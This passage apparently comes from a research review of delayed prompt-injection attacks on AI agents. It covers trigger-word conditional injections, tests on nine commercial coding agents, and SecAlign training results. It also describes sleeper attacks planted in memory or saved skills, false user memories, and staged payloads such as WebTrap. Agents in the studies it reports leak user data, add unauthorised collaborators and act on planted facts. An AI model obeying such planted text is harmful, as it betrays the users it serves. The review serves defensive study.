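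Success also depended on the attacker's goal. Grok-4.20 and GPT-4.1 carried out conditional injections for all nine goals, and Llama-3.1-70B for seven. The Qwen models' successes came almost entirely from one goal, giving an outsider access to a Slack workspace. Injections that asked for unwanted bookings succeeded in 64% of cases on Grok-4.20 and 41% on GPT-4.1, but never on either Llama model. Data exfiltration, which includes sending out a user's files and mail, was among the harder goals, at 22% on Grok-4.20 and 6% on GPT-4.1. Some results are hard to interpret because each goal is tied to one application and one kind of document. The booking injections arrived in hotel reviews, so the experiment can't separate a willingness to book hotels from a willingness to trust hotel reviews.

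### Nine production agents

A model in a test environment has no product around it, so in August 2026 Szczepaniak and colleagues also tried the attack on nine commercial agents, eight of them coding agents. They put the injection in the README, the introductory file, of a code repository they controlled. The user told the agent to download and read the repository's files, then sent a harmless follow-up containing the trigger word. The attack succeeded if private data that the researchers had planted reached their server. Each agent faced 30 conditional and 30 immediate injections, again with two turns for both.

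| Agent | Model | Conditional | Immediate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini CLI | gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 83% | 3% |
| GitHub Copilot | MAI Code-1-Flash, low setting | 70% | 0% |
| Devin AI CLI | Cascade SWE 1.6 Slow | 57% | 0% |
| Amazon Kiro CLI | qwen3-coder-next | 57% | 0% |
| Cursor CLI | Composer 2.5 Fast | 53% | 0% |
| Qwen Code | qwen3-coder-next | 53% | 0% |
| Anthropic Claude Code CLI | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 0% |
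| Google Assistant | not stated | 50% | 0% |
| OpenAI Codex | 5.4-mini, low reasoning | 43% | 0% |

With thirty trials per agent, the true success rate could be from 27% to 61% for Codex and from about 66% to 93% for the Gemini tool, so most of the ranking is noise. Even an agent that scored 0% could have a true rate of up to 11%. But the difference between conditional and immediate injections is not noise. Across all nine agents, about 155 of 270 conditional injections succeeded, compared with only one immediate injection.

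These rates are higher than most in the AgentDojo experiment, possibly for several reasons. The example trigger word here is "thanks", a closing, and closings were also the most effective family of triggers in AgentDojo. A coding agent also has good reason to take guidance from a README, since developers use that file to explain how to build and run their code. The two agents that use the same Qwen model had nearly equal rates, 17 and 16 successes out of 30, so the surrounding software may matter less than the model, though one pair is weak evidence.

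Almost all the named models are small or fast versions, some on a low reasoning setting. The trials therefore show that conditional injections get past the protections of popular products in these configurations, but not how the same products would do with their developers' strongest models. Szczepaniak and colleagues call the trials feasibility evidence and concede that a stronger immediate injection, or one adapted to each product, could narrow the gap. They had not finished notifying the vendors when they published and have withheld the attack texts, so outsiders cannot yet repeat the trials exactly.

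### A model that learned to ignore injections

Developers can train a model to treat instructions in retrieved data as content. SecAlign does this by showing the model pairs of responses to the same input, one that follows an injected instruction and one that ignores it, and training it to prefer the second. Meta-SecAlign-70B is a version of Llama-3.3-70B with this training. Szczepaniak and colleagues tested both on 2,002 pairs in AgentDojo, with these success rates in per cent:

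| Model | Immediate | Conditional, turn 1 | Conditional, turn 2 | Conditional, either turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, no defence | 18.7 | 12.0 | 17.1 | 27.5 |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.8 | 11.8 |

After the training, no immediate injections succeeded, and no conditional injections ran when the model first read them. But 11.8% of conditional injections still ran after the trigger. The training had the least effect in the second turn, where it reduced successful injections by only about a third.

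Llama-3.3-70B's results without the defence also complicate the earlier findings. It carried out 18.7% of immediate injections, while Llama-3.1-70B, a close relative of the same size, carried out 0.1% in the main experiment. In conditional episodes, it acted too early 12.0% of the time and carried out the attack only after the trigger 15.5% of the time, below its 18.7% for immediate injections. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, so the weakness of small models can't fully explain it. The two experiments used different sets of pairs and may have presented tool results to the model differently. Szczepaniak and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, but it shows that the size of the gap between immediate and conditional injections depends heavily on the model and the setup.

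The fair comparison for SecAlign's 11.8% is the undefended model's 27.5%, a reduction of 57%. Elsewhere the study gives the undefended model a conditional success rate of 34.3%, but that figure excludes episodes in which the text outgrew the model's context limit and the model returned nothing, leaving 1,556 of the 2,002 conditional episodes. An empty reply cannot carry out an attack, so including those episodes lowers the rate. The researchers did not record empty replies in the SecAlign run, so they could not exclude them there. Comparing 11.8% with 34.3% would therefore overstate the reduction as 66%. The researchers estimate that the SecAlign rate would be 2 to 3 points higher if empty replies were excluded.

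They then trained Meta-SecAlign-70B further on 1,200 examples of the two-turn attack. Each example included the planted text, a harmless trigger from the user, and a preferred response in which the model did nothing. They kept "thanks", "bye", "ok" and "sure" out of the examples to test whether the training would carry over to new triggers. After 50 training steps the success rate fell from 11.8% to 9.6%, a small but statistically significant reduction. It then rose to 9.7% after 100 steps and 10.4% after 150.

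### Why might waiting help?

Szczepaniak and colleagues explain the effect in several ways, but they designed their experiment to measure it, not to separate its causes.

Szczepaniak and colleagues most often suggest that a conditional injection supplements the user's request. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) offers some outside support. Injections that ordered GPT-5 to drop its task mostly failed, and the model went on with the user's request. The ones that worked presented the harmful action as a step towards the user's own goal, such as creating a calendar event. But those injections were immediate, so an attacker can benefit from cooperative framing without any delay. The paired experiment changed framing and delay together. An immediate injection that asked for the action as a final step after the summary would have separated their effects,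 but Szczepaniak and colleagues don't report one.

The model may instead take the user's phrase as authorisation. The success of "thanks" counts against a simple version of this idea, as it did in the Gemini cases. But a model might still treat "thanks" as a sign that the user is content with everything in the conversation, including the planted instruction. The paired experiment did not test this weaker version.

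Another possibility is that the models saw few conditional injections in training. The continued training of Meta-SecAlign-70B is the closest test of this explanation and gives it little support. It used 1,200 examples of exactly this attack but removed only a fifth of the remaining successes, fewer than expected if a lack of examples were the main cause. The training was short, though, and the researchers held the most common triggers out of it, so a larger and more varied set might do better. Detectors gained much more from retraining on conditional examples, but that is a separate question because a detector only has to recognise the text, not decide what to do. Outsiders don't know what the commercial models' training data contained.

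Szczepaniak and colleagues attribute the SecAlign result to the planted text having moved into the trusted conversation history by the second turn, which fits the finding that every remaining success came in that turn. But position alone cannot be enough, because immediate injections are also in the history by then, and in the main experiment no model carried one out in the second turn. The condition must contribute something, perhaps because it leaves the instruction still to be carried out after the model has finished with everything else in the document. The model may treat an immediate instruction it has already passed over as needing no further action.

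None of these explanations accounts for the differences between models. Grok-4.20 obeyed a third of the conditional injections and the Qwen models obeyed about one in fifty, although the planted texts, their position and the users' phrases were the same.

### Longer sessions and newer models

All the episodes last two turns. In a real session the user might say "thanks" forty messages and an hour later, after the framework has summarised or dropped the email, or after the subject has changed. Szczepaniak and colleagues don't establish whether a planted instruction would still work then. Their AgentDojo runs also used a one-line system prompt telling the model to be a helpful assistant. Many real products add instructions about untrusted content, and the experiment doesn't measure how much these would help. The production trials include such protections, but on cheaper models.

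The models in the main experiment are not the strongest available either. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 date from 2024, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-flash from 2025. Grok-4.20 is newer, but the researchers ran it without reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it acts. It isn't clear how reasoning would change the result. In tests without added safeguards, Anthropic found that injections succeeded more often against Claude Opus 4.8 with extended thinking (31.5%) than without it (17.8%), but slightly less often against Claude Opus 5 with thinking (3.7%) than without it (4.3%).

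Other published tests show similarly low rates for some current models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a benchmark in which an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, the average success rate against Sol was 3.77%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The security company Gray Swan estimated the chance of a compromise across 15 attacks at 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation reported in its *System Card*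 (Anthropic, 2026). According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning that they do too well for the tests to tell them apart.

Each of these figures combines many attacks into one rate, with no separate result for injections that wait for a trigger. A combined rate can hide a weakness to conditional injections. Grok-4.20's rate, for example, was 0.0% on immediate injections and 34.2% on conditional ones. A benchmark can also miss the weakness if it ends the test as soon as the model has responded to the planted text, because the trigger never occurs and the attack is recorded as a failure. Current flagship models may well resist conditional injections better than the models in the experiment, but these figures can't confirm it.

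The paired experiment did not test conditions based on who the user is, but Embrace The Red's *Who Am I?* describes injections in Microsoft 365 Copilot that act only for particular users. If such a condition already holds when the assistant reads the text, the attack is targeted but not delayed. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* includes instructions that stay in the session until a later interaction triggers them. *Bad Memory* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, has the closest tests on more recent models, but its instructions are planted in files that the agent keeps, and they take effect in later sessions.

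## What happens when planted content outlasts the conversation?

Szczepaniak and colleagues tested injections that disappear with the conversation. If an attacker's text enters an agent's persistent state, it can also affect later conversations, as the false facts that Rehberger planted in Gemini's memory could. In *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, Li and colleagues call this a sleeper attack and divide it into two stages. In the planting stage, the agent reads untrusted content and some of it enters persistent state. In the trigger stage, a later request causes the agent to use that state, and the agent carries out the attacker's aim.

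The request that triggers the attack may contain nothing hostile. In the earlier example of the invoice address saved to memory, the user's request for an invoice is genuine, and every tool result in that turn may be clean. Anyone investigating the leak from that turn would see an ordinary request followed by an email.

### How old text returns to the context

Li and colleagues define the attack formally. Let s_t be the persistent state at turn t, and let h_t be everything in that turn: the user's request, the state, the tool calls and their results. When the turn ends, an update rule f produces the next state:

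s_{t+1} = f(s_t, h_t)

Let U(h_t) be 1 if the agent achieves the attacker's goal in turn t, and 0 otherwise. A sleeper attack requires U(h_t) = 0 in the turn when the content is planted and U(h_{t+k}) = 1 in some later turn. Li and colleagues compare three kinds of state, which differ in what text needs to persist and in how it comes back.

The conversation history keeps everything, as in the email example, so the agent only has to read the attacker's text for it to stay.

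In products such as ChatGPT, the model writes to stored memory by calling a tool. In Mem0, an open-source memory system, a separate language model reads the conversation and extracts facts worth keeping. Later, the framework may put every stored entry into the context, or only those that most resemble the user's new message. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trojan Hippo Bench* that a stored entry returns in the system prompt, next to the operator's instructions, and no longer as a tool result. Models trust the system prompt more than tool results, so storing the attacker's text gives it more authority.

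An attacker can plant text in a saved skill by getting the agent to add it to the skill's instructions. The agent then reads the text again when it next opens the skill for a job. The benchmark by Li and colleagues has 21 skills for whole categories of work and 309 for single tools, and the agent is supposed to read the category skill first. A note in one category skill can therefore reach every job in that category, and the agent reads it as part of a procedure it is meant to follow.

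### Three strategies and 1,896 cases

Li and colleagues built 474 attack scenarios. Each pairs a request that makes the agent read the attacker's text with a later request that is harmless on its own. They made four versions of every scenario, one for each kind of state plus a single-turn baseline that asks for the harmful action immediately, and ran all 1,896 cases on seven models. The harms include unauthorised payments, account takeovers, unsafe control of physical devices and leaks of private data.

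The scenarios use three strategies. In the first, the agent stores a dormant instruction, much like the conditional injections in earlier sections.

In the second, the attacker lacks a detail that the attack needs, so the instruction makes the agent ask the user for it first. In one run, Qwen3.5-Plus had stored such an instruction in a skill for location searches. When the user asked for coffee shops, the agent asked for the identifier of a private code repository and the name of a collaborator, added the collaborator to the repository, and then listed the coffee shops. The user gave accurate answers but had not authorised the change.

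In the third strategy, the agent stores a corrupted fact with no instruction attached. In one run, a user asked Qwen3.5-Flash to remove a discontinued product from an online shop, using the product number on file. The model called the right tool for the user's request, but the number on file came from the attacker. A prompt injection may still be needed to get the false value into memory or a skill. After that, the stored entry is only a product number or an address, so a filter that looks for commands would find none.

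All the tools in the main benchmark are simulated. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 invents plausible results for 330 of them, so the researchers can test payments and door locks safely. It also plays the user whom the agent questions, and is instructed to be generally cooperative. The success rates for the second strategy were therefore measured with a user who usually provides what the agent asks for.

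Li and colleagues found language models too unreliable to judge whether an attack had succeeded, so they wrote a rule for each case. A rule might require the agent to look up an account balance and then email it to the attacker's address. Two annotators checked whether the rules captured the intended attacks in 100 random cases and agreed with each other on 97. Both marked nine of the rules as wrong, so roughly one rule in ten may miscount successful attacks, and it isn't clear whether the errors make the total too high or too low.

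### What the seven models did

The table shows the average success rate over the seven models, in per cent.

| Strategy | Single-turn baseline | Conversation history | Stored memory | Saved skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant instruction | 8.8 | 27.0 | 32.4 | 39.2 |
| Instruction that first asks the user | 0.5 | 25.7 | 31.5 | 39.0 |
| Corrupted fact | 14.1 | 68.9 | 40.7 | 58.8 |

Every delayed version beat its baseline by a wide margin, but delay does not explain the whole gap. The baseline text demands immediate action as part of a stealth check, while the text Li and colleagues plant in the history reads like a reminder of the user's own unfinished request. They also refined the templates for the three kinds of state on a separate model, but adapted the baseline from an older benchmark. The two versions differ even more for corrupted facts. The attacker asks for the harmful action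 in the baseline, but in the delayed version the user asks for it and the attacker only supplies a wrong value. The paired experiment in the previous section changed only the phrasing, so it is better evidence about the effect of delay.

The benchmark gives stronger evidence that a model's resistance to immediate injections does little to predict its resistance to planted ones. These are the success rates for dormant instructions, again in per cent.

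| Model | Single-turn baseline | Conversation history | Stored memory | Saved skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 24.1 | 37.7 | 80.2 | 62.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.9 | 74.1 | 21.6 | 57.4 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 6.2 | 9.3 | 25.3 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 35.2 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 3.7 | 13.0 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 3.1 | 13.0 | 35.2 | 24.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.1 | 42.0 | 25.3 | 0.0 |

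On the baseline, Gemini-3.1-Pro looks about three times as safe as DeepSeek-R1, but it is far more vulnerable than DeepSeek-R1 with skills and far less vulnerable with the conversation history. GPT-5.4 followed none of the dormant instructions in its history but about a third of those in memory or skills. The ranking changes again for corrupted facts. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest baseline rate, 32.0%, but the lowest rate when the false fact was in the history, 44.7%. Qwen3.5-Flash rose from 0.7% on the baseline to 80.0% with the false fact in the history.

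A model can have a low attack success rate without being cautious. Across four sizes of the open Qwen3 model, the average success rate for dormant instructions rose from 9.3% on the smallest to 24.7% on the largest. The smallest model fell for corrupted facts in its history 88.0% of the time, more often than the largest did, but almost never for those in memory or skills. Li and colleagues suggest that small models are bad at using memory and skills in general. If so, better tool use would make an agent more exposed to this attack.

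### Storing the text and acting on it

An attack through memory or skills can fail because the agent never stores the planted text or because it stores the text and doesn't act on it. For corrupted facts, Li and colleagues found that 68.0% of the writes succeeded and that 73.2% of the stored facts later led to the harmful action. Multiplying the two gives the overall rate:

0.680 × 0.732 ≈ 0.50

By their counts, agents stored 82.7% of dormant instructions but acted on only about 43% of the ones they stored, for an overall rate of 36%. Agents saved instructions more readily than false facts but were more likely to act on a false fact once they had stored it. This makes sense because acting on a stored instruction means doing something the user didn't ask for, whereas an agent can act on a false fact while doing what the user asked.

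If an attack fails after the planted text has been stored, the text stays in storage. Both turns of the main benchmark take place in the same session, so its memory and skill results don't show what happens after a conversation ends. Li and colleagues therefore took the cases where Qwen3.5-Plus or Qwen3.5-Flash had stored the text but not carried out the attack, and triggered them again in a new session. The table gives the percentage of stored items for which the attack succeeded, before and after that extra attempt.

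| Strategy and state | Qwen3.5-Plus, before | Qwen3.5-Plus, after | Qwen3.5-Flash, before | Qwen3.5-Flash, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant instruction, memory | 41.0 | 85.6 | 8.5 | 18.3 |
| Dormant instruction, skills | 27.2 | 28.6 | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| Asks the user first, memory | 29.1 | 41.1 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Asks the user first, skills | 57.2 | 61.4 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Corrupted fact, memory | 60.7 | 94.3 | 27.6 | 57.1 |
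| Corrupted fact, skills | 91.7 | 93.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The "after" rates combine two attempts, so they are not success rates for a new session alone. They still show that starting a new conversation doesn't remove the danger. On Qwen3.5-Plus, about three quarters of the dormant instructions that failed from memory in the first session succeeded in the second.

Li and colleagues don't explain why a new session helped attacks so much with memory and so little with skills. Scoring may be part of the reason. In their example rules for memory, an attack counts only if the agent calls the retrieval tool before it acts. In the original session, the planted text is still in the conversation, so an agent could act on it without retrieving anything, and the attack would be scored as a failure. In a new session, the agent has to retrieve the text from memory. Their data-leak figures are consistent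 with this. When dormant instructions were in memory, 50.9% of runs ended with a completed outgoing message or share, but only 28.8% met the full rule. The main benchmark may therefore understate the danger of stored memory.

### Longer runs and a real agent framework

Li and colleagues tested whether planted facts fade. They inserted harmless requests between planting and trigger, with the trigger as late as the twentieth turn. They ran this test only for corrupted facts on Qwen3.5-Plus. The success rate fell from 62.7% to 40.7% for the conversation history, from 49.3% to 42.7% for memory, and from 68.5% to 63.1% for skills. The final rates for history and memory both represent 61 successes, out of 150 and 143 runs respectively. In the longer runs, planting facts in skills therefore worked better than planting them in the conversation history, but planting them in memory worked hardly any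 better.

The wording of the later request had a much larger effect than its distance. In 50 cases for each kind of cue, Li and colleagues added a harmless detail to the user's request that the user would have no reason to see as a trigger, such as a deadline, a remark about being stressed or the name of an office. With the original trigger, a particular tool call, dormant instructions in the history had succeeded in 12% of cases on both Qwen3.5 models. With the new cues, they succeeded in 64% to 88%.

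Results from simulated tools leave open whether a real agent would behave the same way. Li and colleagues repeated the attack in OpenCode, an existing coding agent, with live web retrieval and real file and database operations in isolated workspaces. Each of two models attempted 150 tasks, and the attack succeeded in 40.0% of them on Qwen3.5-Plus and 39.3% on DeepSeek-V3.2. However, the models were vulnerable to different strategies. Dormant instructions succeeded 46% of the time on Qwen3.5-Plus and 18% on DeepSeek-V3.2, while corrupted facts succeeded 60% and 74% of the time, respectively. The tasks were synthetic and the web request that carried data out went to a local test server, so the experiment tested the agent's behaviour, not an attack on a live service.

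### False memories about the user

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, studied only stored memory, but split the chain more finely:

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(used, if retrieved)

The attacker controls a document, such as a news article, a legal filing or a piece of code, and wants the assistant to save a false statement about the user, such as that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. That statement falls between a corrupted fact and a dormant instruction, because it describes a preference but implies an action. The attacker sees neither the memory store nor the later conversation.

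Pulipaka and colleagues tested 700 pairs of documents and false memories, 500 about how the assistant talks to the user and 200 about what an agent does with its tools. Some models stored too few of these memories to test the later steps, so the researchers put them into the store themselves for those steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, had stored only 15 of the tool-related memories. The table gives the rates, in per cent, for tool-related memories when the model manages its own memory and the user's later request is on the planted topic.

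| Model | Written | Retrieved | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0 | 98 | 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5 | 96 | 79 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5 | 95 | 80 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0 | 95 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 95 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 | 94 | 60 |

Claude's protection comes almost entirely from the first step, saving the memory. It often openly refused to save a false memory, but when one was in the store, Claude acted on it in 60% of the cases where the memory appeared in its context. Multiplying Claude's three rates gives an estimated overall success rate of 3.7%. This method is only a rough guide, since it gives 79% for GPT-5.4, while Pulipaka and colleagues report overall rates of 3.0% to 66.0%, depending on the model, for tool-related memories and requests on the planted topic. For memories about how the assistant talks to the user, the overall rates were 41.0% to 73.9%.

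The attack's success depends more on the topic of the user's later request than on the model. When the request was unrelated to the planted memory, the memory manager retrieved that memory only 13% to 18% of the time for tool-related memories, and the agents used it in 6% to 17% of the cases where they saw it. Overall, attacks succeeded on 0% to 5% of unrelated requests. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that a false memory works best when it looks like useful background for the task, because the assistant can then follow it and still seem to do what the user asked.

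The best-known figure in *Hidden in Memory* is that 60% to 89% of successful retrievals led to the attacker's intended action. This range covers only requests on the planted topic. The abstract in the ICML conference's listing describes it as a share of successful injections, but the full paper's text and results table both use successful retrievals.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried the attack by hand on live chat products. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi in 22 of 25. They chose these attempts from attacks that had already succeeded, so the results show that the attack works on live products but can't be used to estimate how often it succeeds.

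### An email that waits for a tax question

Das and colleagues study an attack on an email assistant that can read and send mail. The attacker sends one email with a dormant instruction, and the assistant's memory system stores the instruction. Many sessions later, the user raises a sensitive subject, such as tax, health or a legal dispute, and the assistant sends the user's message to the attacker. They count an attack as successful only if all the personal details in that message reach the attacker.

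Das and colleagues used an automated search to optimise the attack email separately for each subject and type of memory, then tested the best email on cases not used in the search. They placed up to 100 harmless sessions between the email and the sensitive question. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, after 100 sessions with no added defence. For GPT-5 they reused the emails optimised against GPT-5-mini, because a full search was too expensive.

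| Type of memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, reused emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| List that the model edits with a tool | 85 | 15 | 5 |
| Mem0 | 80 | 85 | 0 |
| Search over pieces of past conversations | 85 | 80 | 70 |
| Past conversations kept until the context is full | 100 | 60 | 35 |

The headline rates of up to 85% to 100% are the worst case for each model attacked directly. GPT-5-mini was much safer when it had to edit the memory list itself. The prompt told the agent to update the list when the user asked it to remember something, which may have helped. GPT-5's low rates are weak evidence that it is safer, because nobody had adapted the emails to it.

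The attack's success rate on Gemini didn't fall steadily as the number of intervening sessions rose from 0 to 100, but the individual rates are uncertain. Das and colleagues report 60 runs per figure, but these come from 20 distinct test cases, and every published rate is a multiple of 5%, as 20 yes-or-no results would give. With 20 independent results, a rate of 85% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 64% to 95%. Das and colleagues also reran the 100-session test 20 times with the harmless sessions in random order. The standard deviation was 43 percentage points for the search over past conversations and 33 for the full context. Whether the attack works can therefore depend on what is next to the planted text in memory.

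### Earlier work with stronger attackers

Researchers often cite two earlier attacks that assumed the attacker had more access than an outsider would. AgentPoison, from 2024, places poisoned entries directly in an agent's memory or knowledge base. MINJA plants them through ordinary queries, so the attacker has to be a user of the same agent. Das and colleagues consider these attacks less realistic than one that arrives in the victim's email. Both attacks showed that bad memories can steer an agent, and later work showed that an outsider can create them.

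*Logic-layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)* (Atta, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) described the delayed form before the benchmarks above existed. It divides the attack into injection, storage, trigger and execution. The first two correspond to Li and colleagues' planting stage, and the last two to their trigger stage. Atta, Bhatt and colleagues ran about 1,700 tests on five models, using encoded payloads, poisoned tools, stored changes to the agent's role and malicious documents in a search index. They also reported single demonstrations on other products, including one on the chatbot platform Poe in which text from an earlier session triggered a command to approve an invoice.

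The paper's framework is more useful than its numbers. The paper reports execution rates of up to 49% on poorly protected systems, but its own results show Gemini 2.5 Pro executing 68 of 96 payloads, or 70.8%. It also reports that 43% of all test cases executed unsafe logic, but the counts add up to 646 of 1,701, or 38%. The 43% is the plain average of the five models' rates, so Gemini's 96 tests count as much as the 400 or so on each other model. The results don't separate payloads that waited from payloads that ran immediately, and between 27% and 51% of the outcomes on four of the models are "warnings", a category for ambiguous responses. None of the rates can therefore serve as an estimate for delayed injection.

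### Can the rates be compared?

The studies share some models, but their results are not directly comparable. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed dormant instructions in memory 25.3% of the time in the benchmark by Li and colleagues, and 85% of the time when Das and colleagues gave it a similar kind of memory. Much of that difference comes from the setups.

| Study | Attack text | Later request | Test of success |
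|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | One fixed template per strategy and state, refined on another model | Written to activate the planted content | Rules on tool calls and their arguments |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | One reusable template from an automated search | Half on the planted topic, half unrelated | A language model compares the memory and behaviour with the attacker's aim |
| Das and colleagues | Emails optimised for each subject and type of memory | On the subject named in the email | All personal details reach the attacker |
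| Atta and colleagues | Several kinds, including encoded commands | No separate results for delayed triggers | The model executes the payload |

The biggest difference may be how much effort goes into the attack text. Pulipaka and colleagues tried an older payload, a fake user review, on the same models and task. GPT-5.4 stored tool-related memories 3.0% of the time with the fake review and 97.0% with the optimised template. A difference that large on one model can easily account for the gap between 25.3% and 85%.

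The framework around the model matters too. GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when Pulipaka and colleagues moved it from a setup modelled on ChatGPT to setups modelled on Claude or Gemini. Claude stayed fairly resistant on tool-related memories even in more permissive setups, which suggests that its resistance comes from training. In the same tests, unrelated requests were so safe because of the retrieval step. Li and colleagues almost remove that step by instructing every agent to review all of its memory at the start of each request and to save useful information for later.

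The rates for stored memory therefore can't be meaningfully compared or averaged across the studies. The studies agree more on two patterns. Text planted in memory or skills loses little of its effect over 20 turns or 100 sessions, and resistance at the planting step doesn't guarantee resistance later, as Claude's results show most clearly.

All of the rates also depend on the user's next request. Li and colleagues wrote requests that would activate the planted content, and Das and colleagues had the user raise the subject that would trigger the instruction in the email. Estimating the real risk would require multiplying these rates by the chance that the user ever makes such a request, which none of these studies estimates. That chance is probably high for an instruction triggered by any talk of money or health, and low for a false product number that matters only when the user deletes a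 product.

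## Why do some injections fetch their instructions later?

A staged payload starts with a small planted text with instructions for the model to fetch a larger payload from another source. This lets the attacker put off deciding what the agent will do, whereas an attacker who plants a memory has to decide in advance. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) proposed staged payloads as one of several ways to hide an injection.

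### A question about Albert Einstein

They tried it in a chat application that they had built on OpenAI's models, with mock tools that returned prepared content.

1. The attacker hides an instruction in a comment in the source of a Wikipedia page about Albert Einstein, where ordinary readers won't see it.
2. The user asks the assistant about Einstein, and the assistant retrieves the page.
3. The comment tells the model to search for a particular keyword.
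4. That search returns a text the attacker controls, and the model follows it when it answers the user.

This all happens in one turn, so the attacker doesn't need a trigger phrase or a second message from the user. An entry check would inspect the page when it arrives, but the harmful text arrives later. The user never sees the result of the extra search, so the text it returns can be as long and blatant as the attacker likes.

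Greshake and colleagues did not run this attack on Bing Chat, because they would have had to plant the text on the public web. They did not measure success rates for any of their attacks, but they report that their prompts often worked on the first attempt.

### Room for a longer payload

The place where an attacker can plant text may be too small for a long payload. Li, Mu and colleagues (2026) give this reason for the two-stage attack in *OTora*, and they also consider such channels too noisy to deliver a long payload reliably. The attack aims to make an agent slow and expensive without making it fail. A short string in an email or web page gets the agent to visit the attacker's site, which holds a hard reasoning problem and a lasting instruction to think at length. The instruction stays in the agent's context and keeps affecting it after it leaves the site. In tests on shopping, email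 and operating-system agents, the attack produced up to ten times as much reasoning text and slowed the agents about tenfold, while they completed their tasks almost as accurately as before.

Most of the attacks in earlier sections don't need that much room. One sentence is enough to ask an agent to forward mail, and even a meeting title can hold a complete attack. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), which compares prompt injection with malware, reprints the meeting title that Nassi and colleagues used to make Google Assistant open a Zoom call. That meeting title is several sentences long and contains the action, the web address and the trigger words. Lack of space can explain staging when the payload is a long puzzle or a detailed procedure, but not when it is a single action.

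### An opening text that looks harmless

An initial text that only points to another page contains little for a detector to flag, because legitimate documents often include links and references to setup guides. But the fewer instructions the text gives, the more the attack depends on the agent choosing to open the link.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) offer evidence on both points in *WebTrap*. They tested browser agents, which complete tasks by clicking through web pages or folders, on simulated sites modelled on GitLab and Reddit. The user asked the agent to find a page several clicks away and answer a question from it. Each site also had a restricted area where the attacker wanted the agent to carry out a harmful operation.

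The attacker in this experiment can plant up to three texts in the unrestricted part of the site and knows its layout, but doesn't know the user's task or what the restricted area looks like. The first text only sends the agent to another page, and the later ones contain the attacker's goal. The last text also tells the agent to go back and finish the user's task.

Liu and colleagues compared WebTrap with six existing attacks. The table shows the results, as percentages, for the 24 GitLab cases, with one attempt at each, on the model DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus.

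| Length of the user's task | Strongest rival attack completed | WebTrap completed | User's task finished under WebTrap | User's task finished with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.2 | 50.0 | 91.7 | 100.0 |
| Medium | 25.0 | 58.3 | 41.7 | 91.7 |
| Long | 58.3 | 66.7 | 75.0 | 95.8 |

The strongest competing attack was a single planted text written by an attacker who already knew the user's task. On long tasks, WebTrap completed only two more cases out of 24, which could easily be chance. Its lead is clearer on short and medium tasks.

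The results for links confirm that a harmless opening can make an attack less likely to work. Two of the rival attacks hid their text in the address of a link and took hold only if the agent clicked it. In 126 runs on long tasks, one never achieved the attacker's goal and the other achieved it five times. Liu and colleagues report that the agents rarely clicked.

Removing WebTrap's opening text cut the attack's success rate on long GitLab tasks from 66.7% to 33.3%. Removing the middle text instead cut it to 37.5%, and removing the last cut it to 12.5%. The harmless-looking opening therefore matters, but the test doesn't show why. Each text directs the agent to the page with the next one, so without the opening, fewer agents reach the rest. Testing the last text alone would have helped separate the texts' persuasive effect from their effect on which pages the agent visits.

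### Did the user's task still finish?

Liu and colleagues call WebTrap stealthy because the agent can complete the attacker's operation and then return to its work. To test this, they ran every GitLab and Reddit case three times and counted what happened within each run. The table gives percentages of the 126 runs at each task length.

| Outcome of the run | Long tasks | Medium tasks |
|---|---|---|
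| Agent achieved both goals | 47.6 | 23.8 |
| Attacker's goal only | 9.5 | 26.2 |
| User's goal only | 33.3 | 25.4 |
| Neither | 9.5 | 24.6 |

When the attack succeeded on a long task, the user still got an answer 83% of the time. On medium tasks that share was 48%, so about half of the victims would at least have noticed that the agent had failed. No rival attack both succeeded and left the user with an answer in more than 17.5% of runs on long tasks or 7.9% on medium ones.

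The attack was less reliable and easier to notice in a simulated file system, where the agent had to find a sensitive file and email it out. It succeeded in 5 of 20 cases with one attempt and in 11 of 20 within three attempts. Four rival attacks never succeeded. With one attempt per case, the agents finished only 40% of their users' tasks, compared with 95% when there was no attack.

In tests on four other models, including Gemini-2.5-Flash and Kimi-K2, WebTrap succeeded in 50% to 92% of cases. All of these models date from 2025, and the simulated sites had no logins or monitoring.

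### Changing the instructions after planting

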